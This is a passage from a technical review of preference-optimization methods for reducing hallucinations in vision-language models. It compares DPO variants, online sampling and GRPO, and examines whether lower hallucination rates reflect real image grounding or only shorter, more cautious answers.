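The fork gains in contexts that the model treats as more like the rejected response than the preferred one. For a one-word edit such as the tomato sentence, the two shares are nearly equal, so the net effect at each word is small. For a rejected response in a different style, the shares can differ widely. The effect is therefore a stronger argument against distant rejected responses than against close ones, whereas likelihood displacement is mainly a danger with close ones. This calculation is a simplification, and Ren and Sutherland leave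 the interaction between the two pushes to later work.

They looked for the effect in text-only models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts, including rephrasings of the preferred and rejected responses. Nearly all of these became less likely during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position in the preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, so the models were giving more probability to their top-ranked tokens, whether or not those tokens matched the preferred response.

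Their remedy is to train the model to imitate both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, which makes the rejected ones more likely. With Qwen1.5-1.8B, the resulting answers were slightly worse before DPO, winning 47 percent of comparisons against the standard procedure according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four epochs of DPO, they won 69 percent according to ChatGPT and 60 percent according to Claude. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the procedure as a way of making rejected responses more on-policy, in the looser sense. It suits conversation data, where rejected answers are often reasonable, but is less attractive for hallucinations, because the model would first have to learn to write hallucinated words such as "rifle".

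Another approach changes the optimiser and keeps the data the same. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where the downward push makes errors grow fastest. It proposes sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flatter regions by computing each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher.

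Pushing down rejected responses late in training is not always harmful, however. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward and downward parts of the DPO gradient and checks whether each moves the model towards particular targets. For targets outside the training distribution, the downward part worked against the upward part at first and helped later. The paper suggests that the downward part may partly explain why DPO generalises better than imitation. If so, dropping rejected responses once they become unlikely could weaken generalisation.

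### Cooling the push on unlikely responses

Cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO) is the most direct attempt to deal with squeezing in VLMs. It keeps a fixed data set but weakens the push on a rejected response as that response becomes less likely under the model. The published version is *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues.

Before preference training, the model imitates the preferred responses under a constraint on the rejected ones. With averages taken over a batch, the loss is

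$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)+\lambda\max\big(0,\;C+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,m)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues say that the second term stops the model from dismissing rejected responses too early, but the formula does the reverse. It applies a penalty when the log probability of the rejected responses is above $-C$, which pushes it down to that level, and nothing in the term prevents it from falling further. Their description resembles Ren and Sutherland's remedy, but the loss is closer to a mild form of preference training that stops once the rejected responses are unlikely enough.

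In the second stage, the cooling weight depends on $h(y_l,m)$, the average log probability per token of the rejected response under the current policy:

$$w_c=\sigma\left(\frac{h(y_l,m)-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w-w_c\,r_l)$$

The implicit rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the same as before, so the loss is DPO-Shift with a factor that changes as the model does. With the defaults $\ell_{\text{floor}}=-3$ and $\tau=1$, a rejected response with an average log-probability of −1 per token gets a weight of 0.88, and one with an average of −5 gets 0.12. The cooling weight depends on how likely a response is now, which better indicates whether a mistake is stale than the change in likelihood relative to the reference model that ordinary DPO uses.

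An average over tokens is not very sensitive to small edits, though. Suppose a rejected caption has 12 tokens, and the model gives 11 of them a probability of 0.8. The cooling weight is 0.94 if the remaining token, the wrong word, has a probability of 0.6, and 0.88 if it has a probability of one in 10,000. The method would treat a likely wrong word, such as "fork", nearly the same as an almost impossible one, such as "rifle".

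Zhang and colleagues describe their rejected responses as mainly on-policy, but in the main experiments GPT-4o writes them by making minimal changes to the preferred captions. Apart from the beam-search comparison discussed earlier, these experiments therefore use errors injected into a fixed data set. They don't test whether updating the rejected responses with the model's own new mistakes helps.

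The model was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, trained on COCO captions, with three quarters of the data for the first stage and the rest for the second. CW-DPO reached a CIDEr score of 142.6, compared with 136.5 for imitation and 136.9 for DPO. PPO and GRPO, reinforcement learning methods that normally sample throughout training, reached 139.2 and 138.2. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, CW-DPO scored 74.6 percent and DPO 71.1. All scores are averages of five runs, and none measures hallucination directly.

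Zhang and colleagues also examined how much training disturbed the model. They trained it on 10,000 simple examples and compared its output probabilities on 1,000 others before and after:

| Measure | DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the top token | often above 80% | 50–60% |
| Calibration error after training | 0.25 | 0.08–0.10 |

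Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and Jensen–Shannon distance also measures how much two distributions differ. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It rose from 0.12 to 0.25 with DPO, so the model became overconfident, as the squeezing account predicts. Almost any account would predict less disturbance from a weaker push, but the CW-DPO model also scored higher on CIDEr for caption quality, so it did not simply learn less.

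The comparison may overstate the effect of the cooling weight. Zhang and colleagues say both runs started from a model trained with the constrained first stage, and report a CIDEr score of 137.2 for DPO. In an earlier version, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues list the same score for ordinary imitation followed by ordinary DPO. If both scores come from the same run, part of the difference comes from the first stage.

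The ablations point the same way:

| Version | CIDEr | MMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 142.6 | 74.6 |
| Constant cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6 |
| First stage only | 140.7 | 72.9 |
| First stage without rejected responses | 138.9 | 72.8 |
| Second stage only | 137.6 | 71.8 |
| Very easy rejected responses left in | 137.4 | 73.4 |

The first stage alone accounts for most of the gain over ordinary imitation. Letting the cooling weight vary raises CIDEr by 1.1 points over a constant weight, about what would be expected if the weight hardly varies on small edits. The earlier version of the paper reports that CIDEr stayed between 141.8 and 142.6 for $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ values from −5 to −2, which also suggests that the exact weight matters little.

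The last row is better evidence for the underlying concern. When very easy rejected responses were left in the data, the second stage made the captions worse than they had been after the first. This is puzzling, because the cooling weight should already have reduced the push on these responses to almost nothing. Either the weight doesn't reduce the push that much, or these responses do harm in some other way.

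The earlier version also supports weakening only the rejected half of a pair. Reducing the weight of the whole pair when it was easy scored 140.5, no better than the first stage alone.

Of the work covered here, the study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to showing how rejected responses become outdated during training. They wrote wrong captions by hand for three photographs, sorted them into easy, medium and hard, and tracked their cooling weights over 500 epochs. The weights fell first for the easy captions, then for the medium ones, and stayed high longest for the hard ones. Three photographs are too few to establish a general rate. A falling weight also shows only that a caption has become less probable, and the model may never have generated that caption.

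CW-DPO needs little compute compared with sampling. The first stage roughly doubles the compute per step, because the model has to process the rejected responses too, and the second stage adds almost none to ordinary DPO. According to the abstract, CW-DPO halves the number of steps to convergence, but the main comparisons are of final scores.

### What the theory of samplers shows

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) prove in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* that the choice of response pairs can change how fast DPO converges. This result is sometimes cited in support of renewing the data. Their proof assumes a small, fixed set of responses, each with its own logit. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and every update uses the exact gradient averaged over all possible pairs.

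With $\rho(y)$ again standing for the log ratio of policy to reference probability, the quantity that has to converge is the error in the learned difference between any two responses:

$$\delta(y,y')=r(y)-r(y')-\beta\big(\rho(y)-\rho(y')\big)$$

If the pairs come uniformly from the whole set, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. This is linear convergence, meaning each update removes at least a fixed share of the error. With a mixed sampler, the bound is $0.611^{2^T-1}$, which is quadratic convergence, and each update roughly squares the error. These bounds guarantee an error below $10^{-6}$ after 27 updates with uniform sampling and after 5 with the mixed sampler.

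The difference comes from the shape of the logistic function. Close to the solution, the gradient for a pair with margin $M$ is approximately $\sigma'(M)\,\delta$, so uniform sampling corrects pairs with small margins faster than pairs with large ones. To even this out, the trainer has to sample each pair in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(M)}=2+e^{M}+e^{-M}$$

A suitable learning rate then cancels the error in every pair at once, leaving only terms of order $\delta^2$. The constant 2 corresponds to sampling some pairs uniformly, and the exponentials to sampling others so that one response tends to have a high reward and the other a low one. Since the trainer doesn't know the true rewards, the practical version uses the implicit rewards.

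The correction is small, since the ideal sampling weight varies only from 4 to about 5.1 when margins are between −1 and 1. The quadratic rate depends on applying it exactly, which isn't possible in real training because each gradient is estimated from a small batch. When Shi and colleagues add noise to the gradients, they guarantee only that the mixed samplers converge linearly to an error of about the size of the noise. They don't prove a corresponding result for uniform sampling.

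Shi and colleagues find the same linear rate for DPO whether the responses are sampled from the reference model or the current policy, so we can also conclude less about on-policy data from the theorem than its title might suggest. In their account, the faster rate comes from drawing the two responses from different distributions in the right proportions. Choosing the best and worst of several samples approximates part of this scheme, and Yu, Xu and colleagues do something similar when they pair the least and most hallucinated of five answers. In the simulations, however, that part of the scheme had no stable advantage unless it was mixed with uniform sampling.

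Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a VLM. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ responses of ten tokens, so nobody can sample uniformly from them or visit them all. The responses also share parameters, so an update to the spoon sentence changes the probability of the fork sentence. The squeezing effect between different texts depends on this carry-over, which a model with a separate logit for every response cannot represent. The theorem also assumes that the judge's preferences follow a fixed reward, but judges such as detectors and language models make systematic errors. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the problems of large response sets and models that generalise.

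Their experiments with text-only models are more informative about renewal. Every method trained for three rounds on the same prompts, and a reward model labelled new pairs in each round. These are the percentages of test prompts on which that reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the original's:

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF (%) | Iterative-Prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3 | 79.0 |
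| Both from the current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One from each | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

Sampling from the current policy instead of the reference model added 5.0 and 4.5 points, although the theory gives both the same rate. The mixed sampler added another 2.4 and 0.9 points, but the 0.9 is within the variation between runs. In practice, then, most of the benefit came from sampling from the current policy. On Safe-RLHF, this benefit was only 0.6 points after two rounds and grew later. The same reward model labelled the data and judged the results, which keeps the standard consistent but also rewards any habit that exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

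### Two rounds with a hallucination classifier

Yu, Xu and colleagues provide the main VLM evidence on repeated rounds. Their first round, which used reference answers, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench only from 55.00 to 48.67 percent. The second round, which used new samples from the updated model, lowered it to 12.33 percent.

The second round also changed where the preferred responses came from, so the large drop cannot measure the value of fresh mistakes. Even the comparison that kept reference answers as the preferred responses, which reached 24.33 percent, took its rejected responses from the new samples. The experiments lack a second round that uses mistakes collected before the first. If that round reached the same rate with the same preferred responses, the earlier mistakes had not become outdated. Since the first round removed only about an eighth of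 the hallucinated descriptions, the model probably still made many of the old mistakes.

Yu, Xu and colleagues also weight the pairs within a round. A large positive margin means that the model has already learned the pair. A large negative one may mean that the classifier mislabelled it. They give both less weight and favour pairs with margins near zero. The weighting builds on the Rao–Kupper model, a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. With a parameter $\nu>1$ that makes ties more or less common, its probability of a tie is

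$$P_{\text{tie}}(M)=\frac{\nu^2-1}{1+\nu^2+\nu\,(e^{M}+e^{-M})}$$

This weight is highest at a margin of zero. With $\nu=2$, it is 0.33 there, 0.15 at a margin of 2 in either direction and 0.03 at a margin of 4. Ordinary DPO's weight is not symmetric and rises to 0.88 at a margin of −2, so if the label on such a pair is wrong, DPO trains strongly towards the wrong response.

The weighting conflicts with the sampler theory, which implies sampling pairs with large margins slightly more often. The two have different aims. Shi and colleagues assume a reliable judge and want the difference in reward between every two responses to be accurate, while Yu, Xu and colleagues assume that some labels are wrong and only need the right answer to rank above the wrong one.

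In practice the weighting made little difference. Without it, the second round reached 13.67 percent on Object HalBench, which is about four more descriptions with a hallucination out of 300 than with it. If each round uses the current model as its new reference, every margin also starts at zero, so the weighting treats all pairs the same until training is under way.

### Sampling at every step

*OViP*, by Liu and colleagues, renews the data continuously. At each step, the current model writes 16 answers to a question about an image, and a language model scores each one against a reference answer. Two answers with scores $s^+$ and $s^-$ can form a pair only if

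$$|s^+-s^-|>\max(\delta,\;2\sigma_s)$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the 16 scores and $\delta$ is a fixed minimum. The better answer must also pass one quality threshold, and the worse one must fall below another. Because the required gap grows with the spread of the scores, the rule favours questions with a few unusually good or bad answers. If eight answers scored 0 and eight scored 1, the gap would be at most two standard deviations, so no pair would qualify.

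When all 16 answers are poor, OViP uses the reference answer as the preferred response. This keeps the questions that the model consistently gets wrong, whereas the filter used by Yu, Xu and colleagues discards most of them. The drawback is that the preferred response is then off-policy.

OViP makes the rejected images during training as well. A language model lists the differences between the two answers and describes a scene that would match the worse one, and a diffusion model draws that scene. If the VLM mistook the spoon for a fork, the new image would show a table with a fork. Finished examples go into a buffer, and the VLM trains whenever the buffer holds a full batch of 16, so a question that produces no usable pair doesn't hold up training. Some examples wait in the buffer while the VLM changes, but only briefly.

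The loss adds an image term to ordinary DPO. It compares the preferred answer given the original image with the same answer given no image, and then compares that with the answer given the generated image:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_1\big[\rho(y_w,m)-\rho(y_w,\varnothing)\big]+\beta_2\big[\rho(y_w,\varnothing)-\rho(y_w,m')\big]\Big)$$

Liu and colleagues include the term without an image, $\rho(y_w,\varnothing)$, to keep the model's output distribution reasonable. But they set $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.1$, and with equal values this term cancels, leaving the image term of mDPO.

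They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in several ways and combined the results in an index that adds up rescaled improvements on five benchmarks. For descriptions, the index uses F1 scores, so a model can't improve it just by mentioning fewer objects. The last column adds up the changes in accuracy on four general benchmarks:

| Training | Object HalBench, response level (%) | AMBER, coverage (%) | Index | General accuracy |
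|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 50.0 | – | – |
| DPO, fixed data | 26.6 | 48.9 | 1.65 | −3.86 |
| DPO, repeated rounds | 27.1 | 48.7 | 1.31 | −2.98 |
| mDPO, fixed data | 25.5 | 48.6 | 2.99 | −3.05 |
| GRPO, two epochs | 35.0 | 51.2 | 6.75 | −3.83 |
| OViP | 33.2 | 51.1 | 9.58 | +0.88 |
| OViP, two epochs | 29.5 | 51.6 | 10.00 | −1.01 |

Repeated rounds of DPO did no better than DPO on fixed data, and the two were within a percentage point of each other on both hallucination and coverage. In the text-only experiments, by contrast, sampling from the current policy clearly helped.

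OViP has a much better index than the methods with fixed data but a higher hallucination rate on Object HalBench, so fixed data is the better choice if only that rate matters. OViP's index is better because its descriptions keep their coverage and it does better on open questions. On LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, it scored 63.1, compared with 56.7 for DPO and 57.2 for the original model. That benchmark has only 60 questions and GPT-4o grades the answers, so a few answers can shift the index noticeably.

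OViP differs from repeated DPO in its schedule, but it also selects pairs by their gap and adds generated images. With fixed data, moving from DPO to mDPO raised the index by only 1.34, so image pairs alone seem unlikely to explain a gain of almost 8. GRPO helps separate the causes because it samples continuously and uses no image pairs.

### Rejected responses without pairs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that also starts from a group of answers to the same question. It doesn't form pairs. Each answer receives an advantage, its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation:

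$$A_i=\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Every below-average answer therefore acts as a rejected response. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. If 12 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If 15 are right, the single wrong answer has an advantage of −3.87. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

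The method adjusts as the model's mistakes change. Over many samples, the push against a mistake weakens as the model makes it less often, but more slowly than the mistake declines, because dividing by the standard deviation gives each rare mistake more weight. In the example above, four wrong answers in a group receive a total push of 6.9, while a single wrong answer receives 3.9. As the fork becomes rare, it appears in fewer groups, and if the knife replaces it, the knife starts to appear. A fixed pair, by contrast, returns in every epoch whether or not the model still makes the mistake. Continuous sampling also limits squeezing, because it mostly pushes down answers that are fairly probable under the model. Occasionally it samples an improbable answer, which can receive a strong push if it is the only wrong one in its group.

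In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GRPO reached an index of 6.75, much closer to OViP than to either version of DPO. Continuous sampling therefore probably accounts for a good part of OViP's advantage. The comparison doesn't isolate its effect, though, because GRPO also trained for two epochs and uses all the scores in a group instead of selected pairs. GRPO lost about as much general accuracy as DPO with fixed data. With the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, continuous sampling again preserved more coverage on AMBER (52.4 percent for GRPO against 50.6 percent for DPO with fixed data), at a slightly higher object-level hallucination score (3.8 against 3.6).

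Continuous sampling isn't always the better choice. In Zhang and colleagues' captioning results, CW-DPO outscored GRPO using a fixed set of GPT-4o's edits. However, their test scored captions on resemblance to human captions, which gives an obvious advantage to a method that imitates those captions directly. OViP's benchmarks give more credit for complete and correct answers, however they are worded.

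Sampling also takes a lot of compute. OViP's training data contain 4,013 combinations of image and question, so sampling 16 answers for each means generating and scoring about 64,000 answers, even if each combination is used only once. OViP also has to generate images.

Finding each useful mistake also takes more samples as the model improves. If the error rate on every question falls from 12 to 2 percent, the chance that 16 answers to a question include at least one mistake drops from 87 to 28 percent. A trainer could save effort by sampling mainly from questions the model recently got wrong, but would then be slower to notice new mistakes on the others.

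## Whether fewer hallucinations mean better use of the image

OViP's descriptions contained more hallucinations than those of a model trained with DPO on fixed data, but they also mentioned more of the objects that were in the image. A VLM can lower its hallucination rate without learning to recognise objects any better. If it stops mentioning cutlery, for example, it will no longer invent forks, but it will also leave out spoons that are in the image.

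### Counting omissions as well as errors

Liu and colleagues, who developed OViP, retested four published versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used the same measures as for OViP, including F1 scores that combine accuracy and coverage:

| Model | Object HalBench, response level (%) | Object HalBench, F1 | AMBER, coverage (%) | AMBER, F1 | Index | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.38 | 72.40 | 50.0 | 65.01 | – | – |
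| HA-DPO | 37.15 | 73.81 | 49.4 | 64.86 | 1.52 | −11.59 |
| HALVA | 43.40 | 76.01 | 52.9 | 67.78 | 9.08 | −7.36 |
| RLAIF-V | 9.35 | 69.78 | 49.8 | 65.79 | 1.37 | −6.74 |
| OPA-DPO | 6.37 | 63.26 | 45.2 | 61.79 | −5.60 | −11.82 |

OPA-DPO, which trains the model to imitate corrected answers before DPO, has the lowest hallucination rate and also the lowest F1 on both sets of descriptions. Its general accuracy fell by a total of 11.82 points over four benchmarks, or about 3 points per benchmark. In the 13B version, the hallucination rate also fell, from 46.18 to 5.88 percent, and F1 fell from 76.73 to 64.46.

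HALVA, by contrast, still hallucinates in 43.40 percent of responses, the most of the four, but has the highest F1 scores. Its rejected responses replace phrases one for one, so the chosen and rejected responses mention about the same number of things. Training on these pairs therefore does little to favour responses that mention less, which may be why coverage rose.

The index makes OPA-DPO look worse than its individual scores do. OPA-DPO improved on three of the five benchmarks in the index and had the best 7B results on two of them, MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild. The published index values match a formula that divides each model's change on a benchmark by OViP's change after two epochs, then doubles the result. OViP gained only 1.78 points of F1 on Object HalBench, so a point lost there lowers the index about twice as much as a point lost on LLaVA-Bench. The individual benchmark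 scores are a fairer basis for comparison.

### How a pair can teach omission

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, show how easily training can make a model say less. They produce rejected responses by adding a false hint to the prompt, such as that an absent object is present, and preferred responses by adding a true hint. At first they added a hint for only one of the two responses. With Qwen2-VL-7B, this gave rejected descriptions that averaged 185 tokens and preferred ones that averaged 95. After training on these descriptions alone, the model's captions were more than 70 percent shorter.

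The DPO loss compares log probabilities summed over each response's tokens, so a difference in length can change the margin. Suppose training lowers the log probability of every token by 0.1, regardless of content. A 185-token rejected response loses 18.5 in total and a 95-token preferred response loses 9.5, so at $\beta=0.1$ the margin grows by 0.9 without the model learning anything about the image.

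Khayatan and colleagues found two ways to match the lengths. Adding opposite hints for the two responses gave averages of 106 and 103 tokens. Replacing one sentence of a description with a false opening and letting the model continue from there gave averages of 173 and 172.

Pairs of equal length can still make a model more reluctant to say that something is present. Khayatan and colleagues tested this with HalluScope, their benchmark of COCO photographs. It asks about objects that are present and about absent ones that would fit the scene. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 pairs at a time, sorted by how the two responses differed:

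| Training pairs | Accuracy on present objects (%) | Accuracy on likely but absent objects (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 58.5 | 76.7 |
| Same objects, different details | 88.4 | 74.8 | 81.6 |
| An object that only one response mentions | 74.7 | 89.0 | 81.8 |
| Half of each | 80.8 | 84.7 | 82.7 |

All three sets raised the average by about five or six points, so the model got better at telling present objects from absent ones. But using the second set instead of the first only replaced errors on absent objects with errors on present ones. Khayatan and colleagues attribute this to the second set having more pairs whose preferred answer is negative. Results on absent objects alone would make the second set look much better.

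Image pairs carry a similar risk. Suppose the preferred response describes broccoli, carrots and a spoon, and the rejected image is the same picture edited to replace the spoon with a fork. Training lowers the probability of the whole response for that image, including the mentions of broccoli and carrots, which are still there. *HII-DPO* warns that this can make a model conservative. A loss that scores only the words the edit made false would avoid the problem.

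### Matching the gains by stopping early

If preference training reduces hallucinations mainly by making a model say less, a model without that training should hallucinate about as rarely when it is made to say less. Lee (2026) tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* by adding a constant to the logit of the end-of-response token. A larger constant makes the model stop sooner. Lee raised it until the model without preference training mentioned the same share of the objects in the image as a preference-trained one, then compared their hallucination rates.

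Let $H_0$ be the original model's rate, $H$ the trained model's and $H_s$ the rate of the original model when it stops early. Early stopping then reproduces this share of the gain:

$$\frac{H_0-H_s}{H_0-H}$$

On 500 COCO photographs, RLAIF-V lowered the object-level CHAIR score from 14.4 to 3.4. The original model scored about 7.6 when it stopped at the same coverage, so early stopping accounts for 61 percent of the improvement. Lee also tested CHAIR-DPO, the detector-based method of Compagnoni and colleagues, and CSR, in which the VLM scores its own responses with help from CLIP:

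| Model | CHAIR, object level | Coverage (%) | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption | Share reproduced, COCO (%) | Share reproduced, AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | 80.5 | 90 | 3.2 | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 2.2 | 61 | 20 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 78 | 2.1 | 77 | 64 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75 | 2.2 | 86 | 103 |

On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares were 58, 61 and 74 percent. HA-DPO's gain was too small for a stable estimate. The evidence for a real improvement is strongest for RLAIF-V, particularly on AMBER, where it lost little coverage. CSR's gain on AMBER disappears in this comparison.

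Comparing caption lengths would not have revealed most of this. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's but name one fewer kind of object on average. When Lee matched captions by word count instead of coverage, early stopping reproduced at most 22 percent of the COCO gains.

Shorter captions account for only part of the trained models' lost coverage. When Lee made the models write longer captions, the three in the table recovered only 2 to 9 percent of their lost coverage on COCO. About 95 percent of the added mentions repeated objects that the caption had already named. The training seems to have made the models less likely to name certain objects at all.

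Yes/no questions gave a similar result. RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original model on the three versions of POPE. When Lee shifted the original model's answers towards "no" until it said "yes" as often as each trained model, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of theirs. The training had therefore made the models say "yes" less often but had hardly improved their ability to tell present objects from absent ones.

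### When omission is the better mistake

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that OPA-DPO makes LLaVA-1.5-7B more cautious. In their tests, its coverage on AMBER fell from 51.6 to 47.9 percent. On the adversarial version of POPE, precision rose from 89.1 to 95.6 percent, but accuracy fell from 84.9 to 82.6 percent because the model answered "yes" less often.

Half of those 3,000 questions concern objects that are present, so the figures imply that the model said "yes" about 1,070 times instead of 1,340. It gave about 99 fewer false "yes" answers, but also about 169 fewer correct ones. That is an improvement only if a false "yes" does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a false "no".

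For some purposes, fewer hallucinations do mean better use of the image. Yang and colleagues argue that avoiding uncertain claims makes responses more credible, though it leaves some details ambiguous. A person who relies on a description because they can't see the photograph can't easily detect an invented object, but they can ask for more if the description is too brief. For someone checking a photograph for hazards, however, an omission may be worse than an invented object.

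Liu and colleagues count omissions as hallucinations because they treat leaving an object out of a description as assuming it isn't there. This goes too far for ordinary descriptions, since describing an image as "a plate of broccoli" doesn't deny that there is a spoon. Answering "no" to "Is there a spoon?" would deny it.

Lee's results also suggest that the caution is partly justified. On the second set of photographs, the three trained models left out objects that the original model had named, and only 39 to 42 percent of those objects were really there. When Lee added back the omitted objects in which the original model had been most confident, coverage returned to within a point of the original level, but more than half of the additions were wrong.

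A model could also say that it is unsure. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference training to teach this. The paper notes that models trained only to imitate refusals often refuse questions they could have answered, so models trained to express uncertainty should also be checked for unnecessary refusals.

### Disagreement between tables

Comparisons between methods also depend on whose table one reads. Four papers give these results for POVID, with the original LLaVA-1.5-7B before the arrow:

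| Reported by | AMBER, CHAIR | AMBER, hallucination rate (%) | Object HalBench, response level (%) | Object HalBench, object level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 7.7 → 7.4 | 34.7 → 34.3 | 55.7 → 50.7 | 16.0 → 15.3 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues | 7.7 → 5.0 | 34.7 → 28.6 | 55.0 → 36.7 | 16.0 → 15.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | – | – | 53.6 → 48.1 | 25.2 → 24.4 |
| Lee | 7.5 → 9.8 | – | – | – |

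Depending on the paper, POVID barely changes the CHAIR score on AMBER, improves it by a third or makes it clearly worse. The disagreement is large enough to reverse a ranking. Yang and colleagues and Yu, Xu and colleagues both list a hallucination rate of 32.2 percent on AMBER for HALVA, but this is better than POVID's rate in the first paper's table and worse in the second's.

Small differences in software are unlikely to explain gaps of this size. Lee ran RLAIF-V in two implementations and got different captions for 123 of 500 photographs, but the CHAIR scores were nearly the same, at 3.39 and 3.42. Different prompts, sampling settings, model files or ways of extracting objects could matter more. The papers don't give enough detail to tell which is responsible.

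A new method that beats POVID's published score by a few points has therefore not shown much unless the same team tested both models.

### From LLaVA-1.5 to newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and newer open models start with different weaknesses. Khayatan and colleagues ran several untrained models on HalluScope, which also includes questions that take an absent object for granted. One asks what logo is on a batter's baseball cap when there is no cap. On the photographs with COCO's own object labels, the accuracies were:

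| Model | Present objects (%) | Likely but absent objects (%) | False premises (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 64.9 | 41.6 |

The newer models still accept many false premises, but they would benefit less from training that mainly teaches a model to say "no". Khayatan and colleagues trained the first two models and tested them on CP-Bench, which has equal numbers of questions with true and false premises, so a model that always accepts or always rejects the premise averages 50 percent.

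Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted every true premise and rejected 0.5 percent of the false ones. After training, it accepted 75.5 percent of the true premises and rejected 71.2 percent of the false ones, which raised the average of the two rates from 50 to 73 percent. Qwen2-VL-7B's average rose from 54 to 69 percent. Both models became better at telling true premises from false ones, though each now rejects about a quarter of the true ones.

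Qwen2-VL-7B improved less on false premises when trained on pairs made from LLaVA's responses than on pairs made from its own. Reusing an old data set on a new model may therefore understate what the method can do.

Results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B are mixed. VaPR's average gain shrank to 1 percent on this model, while *HII-DPO* reported a much larger drop in hallucinations than Zou and colleagues did. But the model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench before training was 15.0 percent in one paper and 40.7 percent in the other, so these results don't show which method worked better. There is some encouraging evidence on coverage. Lee reports that Long and colleagues found that DPO improved Qwen2.5-VL on a caption score that combines accuracy and coverage.

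Comparing models by hallucination rate alone can make a weaker model look better than a stronger one. In Feng and colleagues' tests on AMBER, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated in 75.1 percent of its descriptions, compared with 10.3 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B after PEA-DPO. But Gemini covered 78.0 percent of the objects, while LLaVA covered only 46.7 percent. Longer descriptions are more likely to contain at least one error. If each mention has a 5 percent chance of being false, a description with four mentions has a 19 percent chance of containing an error, and one with twenty mentions has a 64 percent chance.

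F1, calculated the way Liu and colleagues do, is about 84 for Gemini and 63 for LLaVA trained with PEA-DPO. The original LLaVA scores about 66, so by this measure the training made its descriptions slightly worse.

### Changing or removing the image

A more direct test of visual grounding is to change the image and check whether the answer changes. A model can answer correctly from patterns learned in training, without using the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the finding that VLMs often answer questions about an image confidently and correctly when they have received no image. A benchmark score is therefore better evidence of image use when it is compared with the same model's score without the images.

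Researchers have tested few of the methods this way. Feng and colleagues gave LLaVA photographs and copies with key content removed, then compared the language model's vectors at the last token. The two sets of vectors largely overlapped, both in the original model and in a version trained with DPO. This suggests that training on ordinary text pairs had not made the model much more sensitive to the missing content. It is weak evidence about the model's answers, because a small difference between two vectors can change a word.

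Lee had models process fixed captions and measured how far the image made them favour real objects over hallucinated ones. Of the four trained models in the main comparison, only RLAIF-V showed a large effect. Early stopping also explained less of RLAIF-V's gain than of the other three models' gains on both COCO and AMBER. The measure was negative for POVID.

Lee also tested the original LLaVA with swapped images. Among the objects that the trained models had left out, the original model's confidence distinguished real objects from hallucinated ones with a score of 0.68–0.69 when it was given the right image, where 0.5 is chance. With a different image, the score fell to 0.52–0.54. So even the original model's doubtful guesses are based partly on the image.

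Together with results from earlier sections, the direct tests cover these sources of rejected responses:

| Rejected half | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors (VaPR) | Similar images with opposite answers (NaturalBench) | Gains of 0.8 to 3.3 points across six models |
| Injected and provoked errors (POVID) | Effect of the image on object words | Negative |
| The model's own responses (RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR) | Effect of the image on object words | Large only for RLAIF-V |
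| Errors on masked images (*HII-DPO*) | Photographs with an expected object hidden | Mentions of the hidden object fell by almost three quarters |

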